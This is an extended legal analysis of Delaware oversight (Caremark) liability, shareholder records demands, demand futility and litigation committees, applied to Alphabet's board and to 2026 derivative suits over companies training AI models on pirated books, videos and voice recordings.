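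The plaintiffs also tried to use the Massey theory, arguing with less conviction, in Zurn's view, that the board had approved production targets Boeing could not meet safely or legally. But the company had postponed its target of 38 planes a month from the end of 2022 to the middle of 2023, which Zurn took as a sign that the board was adjusting to what it learned. A federal court had already allowed related claims about Boeing's public statements on safety to proceed, but she held that these concerned the company's disclosures and had little bearing on whether its oversight was adequate.

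The reforms that shareholders won in 2021 therefore became the directors' main defense three years later. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and colleagues, recommends clear committee mandates and written records of follow-up for this reason. Their law firm represents Boeing and the defendants, so they had an interest in reading the decision broadly, but the court's opinion supports them on this point. Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee, which also resulted from a settlement, could protect the company's directors in the same way if it meets regularly and records how it responds to the risks it learns about.

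### What happened at trial

Two oversight cases have reached trial in the Court of Chancery. In one, shareholders of Meta, the owner of Facebook, sought $8 billion from its directors and officers after Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained Facebook users' data. The trial opened on July 16, 2025. In a September 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Yehonatan Shiman called it perhaps the first Caremark trial involving a director of a public company. It ended on its second day with a settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *This Week in Chancery Court* (2026). The defendants settled for $190 million, about 2.4% of what the shareholders had sought, and the judge never ruled on the evidence.

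The Blue Bell case went further, reaching trial on February 24, 2026. After the 2019 ruling, a special litigation committee of Blue Bell's board investigated and decided that the company should pursue the claims itself, which is rare. In 2024 the committee handed the case back to the estate of Marchand, who had died in 2022. Blue Bell then argued that a 2020 settlement of another suit over the outbreak, for $60 million, had released the claims. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook rejected that argument in December 2025.

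Blue Bell's head of operations testified that the company found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that Paul Kruse, then chief executive, stopped further testing and sent the ice cream out for sale (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026)). Kruse, who had earlier pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor over the outbreak, defended the company's practices. He said that the board met monthly and kept detailed minutes, and that leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports (Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026)). Cook pressed the company's leaders on sanitation complaints that the US Army, a major customer, had made before the outbreak.

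The testimony about 2011 is most damaging to Kruse. The other directors could say that he withheld information from them, which would help them against a claim that they ignored a known danger. It would help them less against the claim that they never built a system for hearing about food safety, because such a system is partly meant to get information to the board even when an executive would rather not know.

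The trial ended in late March. A week later, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) rated a win for the directors "highly probable" but noted that several days of testimony had raised concerns for the court about how the company reported and monitored red flags. Cook had apparently not ruled by mid-November 2026. Delaware judges have therefore yet to decide after a full trial what evidence proves that directors failed at oversight in bad faith.

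Blue Bell is also unusual because its leaders had no liability insurance. At many other companies, insurers have paid to settle such claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026). Defendants covered by a policy can avoid the risk of a judgment without paying out of their own pockets, which may be one reason trials are so rare.

### How often do these claims succeed?

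Yim and colleagues write that judges once dismissed Caremark claims "almost always" at the first stage but have let them through more often in recent years. Lawyers who follow the field don't give a rate for this change. At least nine claims have survived in whole or in part since 2019: those involving Blue Bell, Clovis, Boeing, Meta, McDonald's, Teligent, Regions Bank, eXp and Cencora, a drug distributor whose directors allegedly overlooked suspiciously large opioid shipments.

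Many other suits failed in the same years. Zurn's opinion cites unsuccessful ones against the leaders of Marriott, MetLife, SolarWinds and Corcept, among others. Neither list gives a success rate, because reporters pick out the suits that survived and a judge who is dismissing a case looks for dismissals. Any count of rulings would also leave out suits that settle before a judge rules on the complaint, as Alphabet's did in 2020 and 2025, and claims that lawyers drop after reading the company's records.

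The record on money is clearer, though it is short. The cases against the boards of Boeing, Meta and Cencora settled for $237.5 million, $190 million and $111 million, all after the defendants had failed to get the claims dismissed. None of Alphabet's three derivative settlements brought the company any cash. A plaintiff who has survived dismissal can threaten a trial, which the lawyers in Alphabet's 2020 and 2025 cases could not yet do. Timing alone doesn't explain the difference, though, since the crashes and the opioid crisis did far more harm than exit payments or a privacy bug.

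Even the large settlements recover only a small part of the loss. Boeing's settlement was about a tenth of what the company paid under just its 2021 agreement with the Justice Department.

### Has the doctrine grown too far?

Shiman titled his post *How Caremark Has Become Oversized*. The argument for that view is that plaintiffs can now obtain internal records, search them for bad news and present ordinary reporting as proof of guilt. The 95 pages against Boeing's directors are a good example. Defendants facing such a claim for billions in damages may pay to settle even if they would probably win. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) points out that Delaware's competitors for corporate charters have used the complaint that its law is hard on directors. Texas, one of those competitors, presumes by statute that directors act in good faith.

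No Delaware court appears to have ordered a director to pay damages after an oversight trial in the thirty years since Allen's Caremark decision. Shareholders of Boeing, Meta and Cencora have won settlements, but parties settle to avoid the risk of losing in court, and a settlement does not establish that anyone acted in bad faith.

Charles Elson, a retired law professor, told Bloomberg Law that before 2019 nobody expected a board to "get caught in the trap." He is not neutral, since he sits on Blue Bell's board, but defense lawyers largely agree. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises large companies, wrote that Caremark claims have become more common but that liability is rare where a board monitors its main risks and documents what it did about them.

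Both views can be correct, because they concern different stages of a case. A claim that survives dismissal has settlement value, even though the plaintiff might well lose at trial. The main dispute is therefore over how readily judges should infer bad faith from a complaint. McCormick's rulings on Regions Bank and eXp suggest that she is more willing to do so than Zurn was in the Boeing case, although the facts also differ. Boeing's board was working on its problems, while the other two boards had allegedly chosen to delay or done nothing.

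The Blue Bell decision could affect settlements in later cases even if the directors win. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told Bloomberg Law that the court could use the case to explain what oversight requires while setting the standard for liability "at such an extreme level that it has no real bite." Later defendants could then point to a trial that directors had won on bad facts, and would have less reason to offer $100 million or more to avoid trial.

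## What must a shareholder get past before a court hears the claim?

Several rules can end a derivative suit before a judge considers whether the directors did anything wrong. The shareholder must have owned stock at the right time and must find out what the board knew without the usual tools for gathering evidence in a lawsuit. She must also choose a court and either ask the board to sue or show why asking would be futile. Even then, a committee of the board can try to take over the case.

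### Owning the stock

Section 327 of Delaware's corporation statute requires the plaintiff to have owned stock when the alleged wrong happened, so someone who bought Alphabet stock in 2025 generally could not sue over a decision the board made in 2022. Delaware courts also require the plaintiff to keep the stock until the case ends.

A shareholder needs only one share to demand records and sue. Holders of Class C stock, which carries no vote, can do so on the same terms as other shareholders. Since 2025, by contrast, Texas has let companies set a minimum holding of up to 3% of the stock for derivative plaintiffs. At the price of Alphabet's June 2026 stock sale, 3% of its Class A shares alone would cost about $60 billion.

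### What Section 220 now covers

Before suing, a shareholder can ask for company records under Section 220. Under the Delaware Code, she must make a written demand under oath, in good faith and for a proper purpose, and describe that purpose and the records she wants "with reasonable particularity." If the company refuses, or doesn't answer within five business days, she can go to the Court of Chancery. McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements* calls that waiting period "nonnegotiable" and warns that a shareholder who makes a procedural mistake can lose her inspection, however good her reasons are.

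A shareholder investigating wrongdoing also needs a "credible basis" for her suspicion, which is a low standard. In March 2026 a divided Delaware Supreme Court held in *Paramount Global v. Rhode Island* that she can rely on sufficiently reliable hearsay and, in exceptional circumstances, on evidence that emerged after her demand (A&O Shearman, *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules*, 2026). News reports that rely on confidential sources can therefore help her (McCarter & English, *A New Playbook for Books and Records Demands*). This matters at Alphabet because newspapers exposed both 2018 scandals.

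Until 2025 the Delaware statute did not define "books and records," so judges decided which documents a shareholder could see. In *Operating Engineers Construction Industry*, the Court of Chancery sorted company documents into formal board materials, such as minutes and presentations; informal board materials, such as directors' emails; and officer-level materials. A shareholder usually got only the formal board materials, but if those were not enough for her purpose, a court could order the company to hand over emails (Perkins Coie, 2025).

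Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) on March 25, 2025, which many saw as an effort to win back companies that were thinking of incorporating elsewhere, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026). Under the amended Section 220, a court can normally order a company to produce only the records on a fixed list:

- the charter, the bylaws and certain agreements with shareholders;
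- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of any action the board or a committee took;
- materials given to the board or a committee "in connection with actions taken";
- directors' and officers' independence questionnaires;
- minutes of shareholder meetings, communications to shareholders generally and annual financial statements, all from the past three years.

The three-year limit does not apply to board minutes or materials. A shareholder investigating how Alphabet came to train its AI models on other people's work could ask for minutes from 2019, as long as they relate specifically to her purpose. She can also ask for the records of a subsidiary Alphabet controls, such as Google, but apparently only for the same kinds of document.

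The court can order a company to produce records beyond the list in two cases. If the company never kept certain records, such as board minutes, the court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent." It can also order other specific records if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary and essential. Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella (2025), lawyers at a Delaware firm, write that emails and text messages now fall under this stricter test. Zeberkiewicz helped draft the amendments.

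Early cases suggest that the stricter test is hard to meet when a company contests the request. A&O Shearman's *Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* describes a ruling in which the Delaware Court of Chancery called this exception a "safety valve" and defined compelling need as a need for pivotal records that are not available from the list. The shareholder won by default, and the court awarded him nearly everything he had asked for because it accepted his well-pleaded allegations as true.

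GenScript, by contrast, defended itself against its shareholder Yingjun Mu, who lost after a trial in December 2025, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Final Post-Trial Order*. The court held that GenScript had already handed over everything on the list, that Mu had proved no compelling need for more, and that he had undercut his stated purpose by filing his main lawsuit before the records case was over. A shareholder therefore does better to wait for the records before suing, as James Martin did with Alphabet in 2019.

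Companies can also redact anything unrelated to the shareholder's purpose and, as a condition of producing documents, require her to agree that her complaint incorporates all of them. Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) notes that these provisions mostly put existing case law into the statute. Incorporation lets a judge read all of those documents, including the parts that help the directors, not just the passages the plaintiff picked out.

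### Would the 2019 plaintiffs get the same documents today?

Alphabet gave the 2019 plaintiffs four groups of documents, according to the *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement*. Most of those documents would still be available, at least in part.

| Produced in 2019 | Place on the new list | Could a shareholder still expect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of the board and its compensation committee | Listed, with no time limit | Yes |
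| Agendas and board packages | Listed if the directors received them in connection with an action | Yes where the directors made a decision, disputable where they only heard a report |
| Communications about meetings | Not listed as such | Emails by which directors approved something, probably; other emails, only on a compelling need |
| Company policies and their drafts | Not listed as such | Versions the board approved, but probably not staff drafts |
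| Executives' employment and termination agreements | Not listed as such | Those that directors received in order to approve them |
| Director and officer questionnaires | Listed | Yes |

The most damaging documents in the 2019 case would probably still be disclosed. The compensation committee's "I approve" emails about Andy Rubin's stock were records of a committee action, and the email asking for approval was material its members received in connection with that action. Disclosure is less certain for the changes to Rubin's severance terms that Laszlo Bock signed in April 2015, because he told the committee about them only afterwards.

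A shareholder with an oversight claim is worse off because she usually complains that the directors did nothing. Suppose managers showed the board a slide about a legal risk in AI training and the directors moved on without a vote. Alphabet could argue that the directors did not receive the slide "in connection with actions taken." The minutes should still mention the discussion, and a court might read "actions" broadly or decide that the shareholder has a compelling need to see the slide. But she would have to argue for a document that she would once have received routinely with the other board materials.

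### What the Delaware Supreme Court upheld

On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld parts of SB 21 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*. Thomas Rutledge, a Clearway shareholder, had filed a derivative suit over a $117 million asset purchase involving the company's controlling shareholder, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. He argued that the new law took power away from the Court of Chancery and eliminated claims shareholders already had. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments, Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* reports.

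The ruling covered Sections 1 and 3 of the bill and concerned its changes to Section 144 of the corporation statute, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026). Those changes protect deals in which a director, officer or controlling shareholder has a personal interest, if the company follows certain approval procedures. The new limits on inspection are in Section 2, as the history note in the Delaware Code shows, so *Rutledge* did not decide whether they are constitutional, but they are in force. Rutledge's arguments would apply poorly to them, since a limit on what shareholders can see before suing does not abolish anyone's claim.

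Section 144 matters little to an oversight claim, because a shareholder who says the board ignored a risk is not challenging the kind of deal the section covers. At Alphabet, it could protect deals like the company's license of hangar space at Moffett Airfield to a company affiliated with Sergey Brin, for about $8.4 million from the start of 2025 through March 2026.

### When can she skip the demand?

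A shareholder who sends the board a demand usually gives up the argument that the directors could not judge it impartially. If they refuse, she has to show that the refusal was wrongful, even though the business judgment rule protects it. Most plaintiffs therefore sue without making a demand and argue that it would have been futile. This is also risky, as some plaintiffs in the Google pharmacy litigation found.

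The current test comes from *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). A pension fund had sued over Facebook's abandoned plan to issue non-voting stock, which would have let Mark Zuckerberg give away most of his shares and keep control. The Delaware Supreme Court told judges to ask three questions about each director who was on the board when the suit began:

- Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
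- Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
- Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

A director is disqualified if the answer to any of the questions is yes. If at least half the board is disqualified, the shareholder does not have to make a demand. She must allege specific facts about each director, and she has to find them before she can question anyone under oath.

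Suppose the ferry company has six directors when Nora sues over the payment to the corrupt manager. One shared in the bribes, another voted for the payment knowing about them, and a third is married to the manager. All three are disqualified, each for a different reason. Three is enough on a board of six, but on a board of seven she would need a fourth.

### Counting Alphabet's directors

Shareholders elected ten directors in June 2026, so a plaintiff has to disqualify five. Alphabet treats seven of the ten as independent under Nasdaq's rules, all except Page, Brin and Pichai. Those rules are only a starting point, because they concern a director's general ties to the company. Delaware judges ask whether a director could impartially decide on a particular claim against particular people.

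A director's tie to the founders counts only if the founders gained from the misconduct or face likely liability for it. This was easier to argue in 2019 because Page himself had proposed the $150 million stock grant. In an oversight case, Page and Brin may be two of ten directors accused of the same neglect, and another director's friendship with them would then not count.

The table assumes that the plaintiff has got past this problem and has a strong claim against at least one founder.

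| Director | Ties or exposure | Likely to count? |
|---|---|---|
| Larry Page and Sergey Brin | The founders, who together control the vote | Yes for a founder facing the claim, and probably for the other |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive of a company the founders control | Probably |
| John Doerr | On the board since 1999; chairs Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm that often invests alongside Alphabet | Possibly |
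| Ram Shriram | On the board since 1998 | Weak without more |
| John Hennessy | On the board since 2004; former president of Stanford, where the founders studied | Weak without more |
| Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington | The only members of both the audit committee and the Risk and Compliance Committee | Only if they face likely liability themselves |
| Frances Arnold | Joined in 2019; no apparent tie to the founders | No |

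On this count, a plaintiff starts with three directors and has a fair argument for adding Doerr. Venture funds affiliated with Alphabet put about $42 million into private companies alongside Kleiner Perkins funds between the start of 2025 and March 2026, and Kleiner funds put about $120 million into Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), the Delaware Supreme Court doubted Doerr's independence from the founder of the games company Zynga, partly because Kleiner Perkins had a large stake in Zynga and other business links to the founder. But Alphabet's board has classified Doerr as independent, which Zynga's board had not done.

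That leaves the plaintiff one director short, and long service with the founders would probably not be enough to disqualify Shriram or Hennessy. Delaware courts do not infer that a director lacks independence just because a controlling shareholder elected them. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the state's supreme court held that demand was required at Martha Stewart's company even though she had about 94% of the votes and was friendly with some of the directors. Investors may see it differently. If both founders voted for Doerr in June 2026, about a fifth of the other votes cast were against him, based on the totals in Alphabet's *2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026).

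A more direct route for an oversight plaintiff is to show that the directors responsible for oversight face a substantial likelihood of liability. If she shows this for Ferguson, Chávez and Washington and also disqualifies Page, Brin and Pichai, she has disqualified six directors. But showing likely liability here requires well-supported allegations of bad faith, so whether she reaches six depends on the Caremark test itself. A plaintiff who can meet that test has little need to examine the directors' investments.

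### Which court?

Delaware law determines whether a shareholder had to make a demand on the board, whichever court she picks, but her choice of court affects how quickly the case moves.

If a shareholder rushes a weak complaint against Alphabet's board into one court, its dismissal could block a better complaint in another. When Walmart investors sued over alleged bribery in Mexico, some went straight to federal court in Arkansas, while others spent years getting records for a suit in Delaware. The Arkansas court dismissed the first group's case for failing to show that demand was futile. In 2018 the Delaware Supreme Court held that this dismissal also ended the second group's case, because both groups were suing on behalf of the same company.

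A shareholder can sue in federal court if she and the defendants come from different states, or if she adds a federal claim. The usual federal claim is under Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, which prohibits false or misleading statements in a *proxy statement*, the document a company sends to shareholders before they vote. Many federal courts require plaintiffs to prove only negligence for this claim, not bad faith, and Delaware's protection for careless directors generally does not apply. Plaintiffs can also argue that every director who approved the document is at risk of liability, which would help show that demand was futile.

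Hennessy wrote in Alphabet's 2026 proxy statement that the board was "actively engaged with management" in overseeing responsible AI development. A shareholder might call that false if the board's minutes showed little discussion of AI, but judges often dismiss such general language as too vague to mislead anyone.

The claim has a bigger problem at Alphabet, because the plaintiff must show that the misleading statement was an essential link in a transaction that harmed the company. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim by minority shareholders whose votes the company had not needed. Page and Brin together can elect the whole board, so Alphabet could argue that its directors would have won whatever the other shareholders had read.

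A company can close this route with a forum clause, a bylaw that sends all derivative suits to the Court of Chancery. That court cannot hear Section 14(a) claims, because Congress reserved them for federal courts. In *Lee v. Fisher* (2023), a shareholder of the clothing company Gap brought a derivative claim over statements about diversity in its proxy materials. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, enforced Gap's clause by six votes to five, even though this left no court where she could bring the Section 14(a) claim derivatively. The majority reasoned that she could still sue for her own losses under Section 14(a), or bring a derivative suit under Delaware law in Chancery. The Seventh Circuit had refused to enforce Boeing's forum clause in a 2022 case against that company's directors.

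No clause of this kind seems to have limited suits against Alphabet. In 2019 the defendants asked the Delaware court to halt its case in favor of the one in California, the opposite of what a Delaware-only clause would require, and the antitrust suit ran for almost four years in federal court in California. But boards can usually adopt such a bylaw without a shareholder vote. If Alphabet's board adopted one, *Lee* would probably keep derivative Section 14(a) claims out of California's federal courts.

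### A committee that can end the case

Even if a shareholder shows that demand was futile, meaning that the board as a whole cannot decide about the claim, the board can give that decision to a special litigation committee of untainted directors. Courts usually pause the suit while the committee investigates, often for around six months. If the committee decides that the suit is bad for the company, it can ask the court to dismiss it, even though the complaint has already survived a motion to dismiss.

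Delaware judges review such a request under *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981). William Maldonado had spent four years suing Zapata's directors over stock options when the company appointed two new directors, made them a committee and accepted their advice to seek dismissal. The Delaware Supreme Court was wary of letting directors judge their colleagues, so it set up a two-step review.

The committee must first prove that it was independent, acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds for its conclusions after a proper investigation. The plaintiff gets limited access to evidence on these points. Even if the committee proves all this, the judge may apply "his own independent business judgment" and let the case continue, for example if the claim looks strong and the committee's reasons look weak. Judges seldom rely on this second step, so most disputes are about independence and the quality of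 the investigation.

The plaintiff's main advantage is the burden of proof. Under *Zapata*, the committee has to prove that it is independent, whereas a plaintiff who argues that demand was futile has to allege facts showing that a director is not. Ties too weak to excuse a demand can therefore be enough to stop a committee from ending the suit. In 2003 the Court of Chancery refused to let a committee end a suit against Oracle's leaders because the committee's two members were Stanford professors and the defendants included another Stanford professor and important donors to the university.

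Alphabet would face the same objection. Six of its seven independent directors list a role connected with Stanford in the 2026 proxy statement. Hennessy is the Shriram Family Director of a scholarship program there, a title that bears the family name of a fellow director whom shareholders have sued in all three settled cases. Ferguson, the seventh, lists no Stanford role, but he chairs the audit committee and the Risk and Compliance Committee, so shareholders bringing an oversight suit would probably name him first.

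Alphabet could avoid the problem as Zapata did, by adding directors. Unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, the Delaware Code lets the sitting directors fill newly created seats. A new director with no ties to Stanford or the founders and no part in the events at issue would be hard to challenge as a committee member.

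## Which derivative suits over AI have been filed, and what do they claim?

A suit over customer data at the phone company T-Mobile seems to be the closest a Delaware court has come to an oversight case about AI. In August 2021 a hacker found an unprotected T-Mobile router and used it to get into more than 100 servers. The company later agreed to pay $500 million to settle class actions over the breach. Jenna Harper, a shareholder, sued the directors in September 2022. She blamed the breach on a program that gathered customer data, and the credentials to access it, in one place. She alleged that Deutsche Telekom, T-Mobile's controlling shareholder, wanted the data for its own machine learning, and that directors loyal to it ignored the danger.

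In *Harper v. Sievert*, Glasscock (2024) dismissed the suit because Harper had neither asked the board to sue nor shown that asking would be futile. The defendants had conceded, for the purposes of their motion, that most of the directors were not independent of Deutsche Telekom. Harper still had to show that Deutsche Telekom had gained from the misconduct, but she alleged no specific facts showing that it had told T-Mobile to pool the data or had used the result, or that T-Mobile's board had considered the plan.

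Glasscock thought the claim belonged to "the genus Caremark," but he did not have to decide whether the directors had failed at oversight. AI was only the alleged motive for pooling the data, and the harm came from hackers, as at SolarWinds. No Delaware court appears to have decided a Caremark claim about the risks of AI itself.

Harper sued without first requesting company records, according to Morris James' *Chancery Holds Plaintiff Fails to Meet Rule 23.1 Pleading Standard*. Bloomberg Law's *T-Mobile Data Aggregation Concerns Probed by Delaware High Court* (2025) reported that on appeal, Justice Karen Valihura suggested to Harper's lawyer that public sources like YouTube videos had not been enough. All five justices upheld the dismissal in February 2025. Writing for the court in *Harper v. Sievert*, LeGrow (2025) simply adopted Glasscock's reasons.

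### The suits of 2026

In 2026, shareholders began suing the leaders of companies that had allegedly trained AI models on copyrighted work without permission. *Before retiring, Tim Cook sued in copyright shareholder derivative lawsuit* (2026), a post on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, counted five such suits by mid-August, involving Adobe, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple. The November suit over Alphabet brought the total to at least six.

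On April 24, an Adobe shareholder filed suit in federal court in Northern California against Shantanu Narayen, Adobe's longtime chief executive, and 13 other current and former directors and officers. According to The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiff alleged that Adobe had trained its SlimLM models, which help people work with documents on mobile devices, on Books3, a collection of pirated books, and on Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The plaintiff also alleged that Adobe's leaders knew about the copyright violations and chose to "ask forgiveness not approval."

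The plaintiff also claimed that Adobe's stock fell more than 25% after the first copyright suit against the company. The plaintiff sued for breach of fiduciary duty, waste and misleading proxy statements under Section 14(a), and accused Narayen and the chief financial officer of securities fraud. The D&O Diary expected the defendants to rely on the demand requirement and the business judgment rule.

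In June, investors accused Adobe's leaders of concealing the company's use of copyrighted material (Price 2026, *Adobe Faces Derivative Claims For AI Copyright Infringement*). This was probably a second suit, since ABA Journal's *Big Tech companies facing new wave of lawsuits over copyright and AI* counted three against executives at Adobe and Microsoft. Perera (2026) reported on July 1 that a Microsoft shareholder had accused the company's leaders of misleading investors about its AI strategy and of training software on unlicensed works. In August, Perera (2026) reported a suit in Illinois federal court over Nvidia's alleged use of pirated books, videos and recordings of human speech.

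Phil Rosen, an individual shareholder, sued Apple's leaders on August 14 and Alphabet's on November 11. No judge appears to have ruled on a motion to dismiss in any of the six suits by mid-November, when the oldest was less than seven months old. Judges may pause the suits until the underlying copyright cases are further along.

### A plan to break the law

The shareholders mainly claim that the leaders of these companies knowingly built AI products on other people's work without permission. This is closer to the Massey Energy case, in which directors allegedly chose to break safety laws, than to a typical Caremark claim. Most of these plaintiffs do not seem to have the evidence for their main claim, so the red flags matter as a second argument.

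The laws at issue predate the current generation of AI models. The Copyright Act restricts copying, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) regulates the collection of voiceprints, the measurable features that identify a person's voice. None of the claims depends on whether an AI model is dangerous, so Rosen could bring the same case over a harmless model trained on stolen books.

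Relying on existing law solves one problem for these plaintiffs, but they must still show that the directors knew the conduct was illegal, and the law on AI training is unsettled. American copyright law permits some unlicensed copying as *fair use*. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the AI company Anthropic had made fair use of books by training on them, but that fair use did not cover the pirated copies it had kept in a central library. A director could therefore honestly believe, perhaps on a lawyer's advice, that training on copyrighted work was legal.

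The complaints probably emphasize pirated data because a decision to download books from a known pirate site would be harder to defend. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, which their lawyers called the largest publicly reported copyright recovery, according to Publishers Weekly's *Apple Sued by Authors for Copyright Infringement* (2025). After that settlement, directors of other AI companies could hardly say they didn't know that pirated books were a serious legal risk, but much of the training that the shareholders complain about took place earlier.

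### What Rosen could show about Apple

In *Rosen v. Cook* (2026), Rosen sued 14 current and former directors and officers of Apple. His lawyers, Bottini & Bottini, worked with Cohen Milstein to lead the 2019 misconduct litigation against Alphabet's leaders. In that case the lawyers had 1,900 pages of internal records. Rosen's complaint describes an investigation based on legal filings, press releases, Apple's online documents and media reports, and it cites no board minutes.

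Public sources supported a fairly strong case that Apple had used pirated books. In April 2024 Apple released OpenELM, a family of small language models, and its documentation listed part of RedPajama, a public dataset. The books section of RedPajama was a copy of Books3, which contained about 196,640 pirated titles. Rosen had less evidence about the models behind Apple Intelligence, Apple's main set of AI features. Apple said it had trained them partly on "publicly available" datasets, and he inferred that these probably included Books3.

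Apple's researchers also wrote that they had trained a video model on Panda-70M, a dataset of about 70.8 million clips from YouTube. Rosen alleged that neither YouTube nor the copyright holders had authorized this. He relied partly on a class action by video creators, who say Apple bypassed YouTube's technical protections in violation of the DMCA.

Rosen offered much less evidence of what the individual defendants knew. He asserted, without citing any document, that every officer he sued, including the executive who runs Apple's stores and personnel department, was personally involved in the details of choosing the training data. He argued that the "tidal wave of litigation" against other AI developers gave the directors "blazing red flags." But an Apple director could not learn what was in Apple's training data from a lawsuit accusing Meta of using Books3. The first copyright class action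 against Apple over AI training came in September 2025, 17 months after Apple released OpenELM.

Rosen also wrote that the defendants "knew or should have known" of the cases. "Should have known" describes carelessness, not bad faith.

Rosen's lawyers appear to have adapted the Apple complaint from one against Adobe. A footnote cites Apple's 2025 proxy statement by a file name that contains Adobe's stock ticker. The Adobe plaintiff called the defendants' conduct a "violation of positive law," and the same sentence in the Apple complaint has "privacy law." Rosen's lawyers refer to eleven directors but name eight, and they list Apple's fingerprint and face scanners among the products that distribute its voice models. They also connect Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment to a suit by music publishers, although the settlement was with authors.

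This suggests that Rosen's lawyers did little work on Apple's board, which weakens his case for skipping the demand, though it doesn't show that his account of the training data is wrong. One of his arguments for skipping the demand is that Apple's insurance would not cover a suit the company brought against its own directors. That would be true at any company with such a policy, so it is weak evidence that these directors could not be impartial.

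### Stock buybacks and proxy statements

Rosen's largest figure is the roughly $45 billion that Apple spent buying back its stock in the summers of 2024 and 2025. He argued that Apple overpaid because investors did not know about the copyright and BIPA violations. An obvious weakness of this claim is that Apple paid an average of about $223 a share, and the shares were worth more than that by the time he sued, based on the market value of more than $4 trillion that Rosen himself gave.

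He also blamed the alleged misconduct for Tim Cook's decision to step down as chief executive, because Cook announced the decision less than three weeks after the video creators sued. The Adobe plaintiff had made a similar claim about Narayen's departure. Timing alone is poor evidence for either claim.

The claim over proxy statements involves two shareholder proposals that Apple's board opposed. In 2024, AFL-CIO funds proposed that Apple report on its use of AI, and objected to training on copyrighted works without consent and payment. A 2025 proposal raised similar concerns about data. In opposing the 2025 proposal, the board told shareholders that Apple conducted "legal review for each component in the training corpus" of its foundation models, and complained that the proposal cited copyright cases against other companies.

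If Apple trained those models on Books3, either its statement about legal review looks misleading or its lawyers saw the dataset and approved it. Either would help Rosen's case more than the lawsuits against competitors do. But he can only infer that Apple used Books3 in those models, not just in OpenELM. He also pointed out that Apple left its earlier assurances out of its 2026 proxy statement, which he called a "tacit admission." Apple might also have dropped them on its lawyers' advice because it had just been sued.

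Rosen bases this claim only on negligence. The federal court's jurisdiction over the suit also depends on it, so the judge could decline to hear the fiduciary claims if the claim failed.

Apple is a California corporation, so California law governs its directors' duties. A California company can't exempt its directors from damages for reckless disregard of their duties, or for a pattern of inattention that amounts to abdication. That standard is easier to meet than Delaware's bad-faith standard, so Rosen could win against Apple's directors on facts that would not be enough against Alphabet's. Adobe and Nvidia are Delaware corporations, so rulings on the fiduciary claims in those cases would be more relevant to Alphabet.

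### *Rosen v. Pichai*

Rosen filed the Alphabet suit in the same federal district, against 13 directors and officers including Sundar Pichai, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The details come from Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026), a report published on a small website two days after the filing. At that point, no court had tested the allegations and the defendants had not answered them.

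According to Bot Mutiny, Rosen alleges that Google trained its language and image models on pirated data. He names Z-Library, a pirate library of e-books, and two LAION datasets, which list links to web images with their captions. He says Google conceded in 2022 that it had trained its image generator Imagen on one of them, LAION-400M. He also alleges that Google took recordings, compositions and lyrics from YouTube to train its music models. Because Google owns YouTube, it may argue that uploaders agreed to such uses in YouTube's terms, which Apple cannot argue.

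In the second part of the complaint, Rosen alleges that Google extracted voiceprints from "hundreds of thousands of hours of human speech recordings" without the notice and written consent that BIPA requires. The allegation closely follows a class action that seven journalists and audiobook narrators filed against Google and Alphabet in Illinois on May 11, 2026, as Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026) shows. The same group sued eight other companies, including Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*.

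The Illinois plaintiffs want Google to destroy their voiceprints, which they say exist only as part of the models' parameters. If they are right, Google could not comply just by deleting recordings, and might have to retrain or withdraw the models. That could cost far more than the damages, and a board would normally want to know about such a risk.

### Stronger warnings than at Apple

Rosen seems to have reused much of his argument from the Apple case. Eslinger quotes the phrase "tidal wave of litigation" from the Alphabet complaint too, and Bot Mutiny found that the Alphabet complaint contains the phrase "ask forgiveness not approval" and the mistake about Anthropic's settlement. But the warnings at Alphabet were more specific, because many of them were about Google itself.

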